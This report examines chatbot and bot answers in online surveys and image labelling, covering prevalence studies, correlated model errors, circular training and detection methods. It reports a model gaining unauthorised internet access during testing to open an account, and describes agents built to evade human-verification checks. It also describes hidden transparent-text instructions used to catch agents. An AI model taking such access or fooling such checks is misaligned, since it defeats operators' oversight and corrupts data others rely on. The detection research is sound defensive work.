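Two reports from September 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether AI models can solve CAPTCHAs. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, describes an episode in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing and tried to open an account on a software site. It was stopped by a puzzle that required it to pick the shape that differed from the others, because it went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*,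 compares this episode with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a puzzle game called "I'm Not a Robot". Neither report gives a success rate, but the first shows that an otherwise capable model can fail a task that a human visitor finishes in seconds.

### How many respondents use them

Paid workers had begun using chatbots for their tasks by the middle of 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 summaries came from a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated the share at around 30 per cent on Prolific, a platform that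 recruits paid research participants. Asking workers not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimate from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building a program that completed whole surveys. It generated a consistent persona, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed with plausible spelling mistakes. It failed standard attention checks in ten of 6,000 attempts. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, taken just before the 2024 US election.

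This showed what a program could do but did not measure how many programs were doing it. In *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), five researchers objected that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false account on a platform that records each member's devices and history. One of the five works for Prolific and another has advised it, but their distinction is sound.

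Four newer studies measured actual use, each in a different way:

- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for written answers that somebody had probably produced with a chatbot, using signs such as pasted text.
- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a search for programs answering alone among 5,200 respondents.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, counted respondents who failed any of five tests for AI.
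- Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' ChatGPT histories to the studies they were completing at the time.

| What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents with suspected chatbot-written answers | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Programs answering alone | 1% or less | 11–16% |
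| Respondents failing a test for AI | 6% | 41% |
| Submissions made with ChatGPT's help | 1% | Not studied |

The three studies that covered both platforms all found far higher rates on Mechanical Turk, but their figures for it range from 11 to over 80 per cent, partly because they counted different things. Some of the 41 per cent may be people who pasted text or looked things up, and 2.4 per cent of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person also failed. The programs found on Mechanical Turk in the search for automated respondents behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the researchers behind that search work for Prolific, which performed well in it.

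Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they could see what workers had typed into ChatGPT. Their 408 volunteers, all weekly users of ChatGPT, made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68 per cent of them had used it on a study at least once, they used it for only 7,100 submissions, about 1 per cent of the total. Twenty-one people accounted for 64 per cent of those. The rate did not detectably rise over the three years. Many volunteers also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't see, so the true rate for these workers may be higher.

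About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so workers use AI on simple formats too. They also ran little risk of losing pay, since researchers paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

### What this implies for casual visitors

Visitors who meet a prompt by chance have much less reason to consult a chatbot. Nobody pays them, and copying a photograph into another program takes longer than clicking "bus". Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common on longer and better-paid submissions, which fits this reasoning. People do sometimes use chatbots on longer forms outside the paid platforms. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers about this problem, in which 5.8 per cent of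 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Bots are a greater concern, because a bot's operator may gain a lot from passing a gate even when a person has nothing to gain from labelling. The mix of responses to an open prompt can also change quickly. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through professional and social networks in September 2025. It received 32 completed responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. An average rate of machine answers from a paid platform would not have predicted this jump.

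Web traffic is a poor measure of how many answers machines produce. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports growth of nearly 8,000 per cent in AI agents on the web, but an IBM specialist cautions that figures for bot traffic largely reflect programs that copy or index pages, which don't label photographs. None of the studies above measured visitors to a login page or people rating chatbot replies, so the share of machine answers in those settings could be well below 1 per cent or far above it.

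### How accurate answers can make a label worse

Five independent people who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 94.2 per cent of the time. If three of the five answers secretly come from one model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives the same answer to the same photograph, those three answers form a majority, and the label is right only when the model is. The label's accuracy therefore falls to 90 per cent, even though the model is more accurate than each person it replaced.

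| Answers from the model, out of five | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 94.4% |
| 3 or more | 90.0% |

A single answer from the model improves the label, because the model is more accurate than a person and, in this example, its mistakes are unrelated to people's. A second copy of that answer adds no information but reduces the influence of the human votes, and with a third copy the human votes no longer affect the label. If the three machine answers had been independent of one another, the majority would have been right 98 per cent of the time.

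The damage depends heavily on how common machine answers are. If 1 per cent of answers come from the same model and are spread at random, about one photograph in 100,000 gets three or more of its five answers from the model. At 41 per cent, a third of photographs do.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives the example of a person who faces the camera but glances to the left. Models from four companies each said three times that the person was looking towards the observer. In one family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and had little trouble with the other three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also found, across 522 visual tasks, that when five or more models failed a task, typically 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason.

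Shared errors can severely weaken majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but counting votes could not identify which one.

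Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the formula is:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding models could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

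### Training and testing in a circle

Shared errors become harder to remove when a model's answers return to its own developer as training data. Suppose the current model assigns a 70 per cent probability to "bus" for a photograph of a tram. Bots that run on this model always answer "bus", and the developer trains the next version, which starts as a copy, on that label. Each update pushes the probability of the wrong answer from 0.7 towards 1, although the label contains no new information about trams. If the bots instead answered "bus" for 70 per cent of such photographs, the updates would cancel out on average and leave the model unchanged.

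Either way, the developer pays for training that adds no outside information. Machine answers can also vary less than human answers would have. In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries classified as machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40 per cent against 31) but were much more alike. They warned that this sameness might degrade future models trained on crowdsourced data, though they did not test this by training one. With labels, the equivalent loss occurs when a blurred photograph that people would have disagreed about gets the same confident answer every time.

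Testing can also be circular when models are scored against labels that another model produced. Suppose a model labels 1,000 test photographs "yes" or "no" and gets 100 wrong. The developer then scores three other models against these labels.

| Model under test | Real mistakes | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the labelling model | 100 | 100% |
| Perfect model | 0 | 90% |
| Model with 100 different mistakes | 100 | 80% |

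The test scores the copy higher than the perfect model. A developer who relied on it would reject an improved model because it no longer made the old mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* contains a mild case of this problem. People wrote the questions and reference answers, which protects the main scores from the worst of it. But Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models under test, sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73 per cent of them to visual errors. Kelly and colleagues therefore call the shares for each cause approximate. They repeated the sorting with Gemini 4 Carbon, which gave the same cause in 84 per cent of cases and put visual errors at 72 per cent. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Gemini 4 Carbon was also under test, and two models can agree because they misread the same picture.

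### Checking that a respondent is a person

An operator can ask for proof of personhood, evidence that a real and preferably unique person holds an account. Prolific's defences include bank-style identity checks and more than 50 screening checks, according to Bradley, its chief executive. The low rates on Prolific are consistent with these working, and Zhang and colleagues observe that enrolment procedures on the better platforms seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. But the platforms also differ in pay and members, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks.

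An identity check also can't stop a verified person from passing on a chatbot's answer, as the people in the study of ChatGPT histories did. Few visitors would show a passport to answer a simple labelling prompt. However, a site such as a bank, which already has verified accounts for other reasons, could use them to check identity at little extra cost.

Behavioural signals require less effort from the visitor. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people in person. The best test flagged answers typed with unusually few keystrokes or a very fast or uniform rhythm. It flagged none of the people and every commercial agent that had received simple instructions. Together, the five best tests detected all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. A seventh expert, who knew the tests in advance, built an agent that the researchers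 never detected, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

That cost protects a survey better than a gate, because getting through a gate may be worth far more than a dollar. A labelling prompt also produces much less behaviour to examine, since a visitor may click once and type nothing. Agrawal argues in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that programs recognise the pictures but complete the puzzle in measurably different ways from people. Agrawal's company works on detecting bots, so independent tests would be more convincing. However, Live Science describes a tool built in 2026 that imitated human browsing well enough to avoid the picture grid some of the time.

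Behavioural checks can also exclude honest people. Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* reports that visitors who clear their browsing data or use a private network can look like machines, and that many systems make no allowance for slow responses or disabilities. Disabling copying and pasting can reduce data quality, as Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, and it prevents a site from using pasting as a warning sign.

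The remaining defence is to use items that models get wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) looked very promising in July. Its tasks require scanning a picture carefully, for example to count separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, and such items become less effective as models improve. Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* had been answered wrongly by at least one model by July. By November, a site that screened users with one of these questions would, at the average rates, have turned away 9 per cent of people and admitted GPT-6.2 Astra 98 per cent of the time.

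Zhang and colleagues had more success with tasks that exploit what models do too well. One kind asks for something few people could do, so a correct answer suggests a program. Westwood's program declined almost all such requests, but a version with several parts worked well in the later study. Another kind hides an instruction in transparent text, which a person doesn't see but an agent may obey. A labelling site could hide an instruction to choose an absurd option, though blind visitors' screen readers might read it aloud too. Agents fail less often when their builders know the tests, so the operator would have to keep changing them.

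### The case for using machines openly

If a model answers more accurately than a visitor, an operator might do better to ask the model instead. For text, there is fairly strong evidence that models are more accurate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that a majority of model answers matched the human consensus well on clearly defined categories of social media post, but less well on subjective ones such as satire.

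Models can be useful even for opinions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that one model's estimate of how a group would judge something was about as accurate as the average of three to five answers from the group. The average of a few answers varies by chance, so a model with a small, consistent error can be just as accurate. Suppose people's ratings of a joke vary around the group's average with a variance of 1, and the model's estimate is always half a point too high. The model's squared error is 0.25, the same as the expected squared error from averaging the ratings of four people chosen at random.

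| Source of the estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One person | 1 |
| Average of four people | 0.25 |
| One answer from the model | 0.25 |
| Average of 100 people | 0.01 |
| Average of 100 answers from the model | 0.25 |

The model is the better choice when the operator can collect only one or two human answers, but querying it again doesn't remove its bias. A site with millions of visitors can get much better answers by asking them, and it also needs some human answers to measure the model's bias.

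Sehgal and colleagues disclosed that they used a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify which ChatGPT exchanges had helped with a submission. They compared its labels with human labels for 100 submissions and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, so readers can judge the result.

When machine answers are declared, an operator can also count the model only once, however many times it answers. In the five-vote example, the majority of one declared machine answer and four human ones was right 95.7 per cent of the time, better than five people alone. With three undeclared answers from the same model, the majority was right only 90 per cent of the time. The operator can also send an expert the photographs on which the model and the people disagree, because it knows which answers are the model's.
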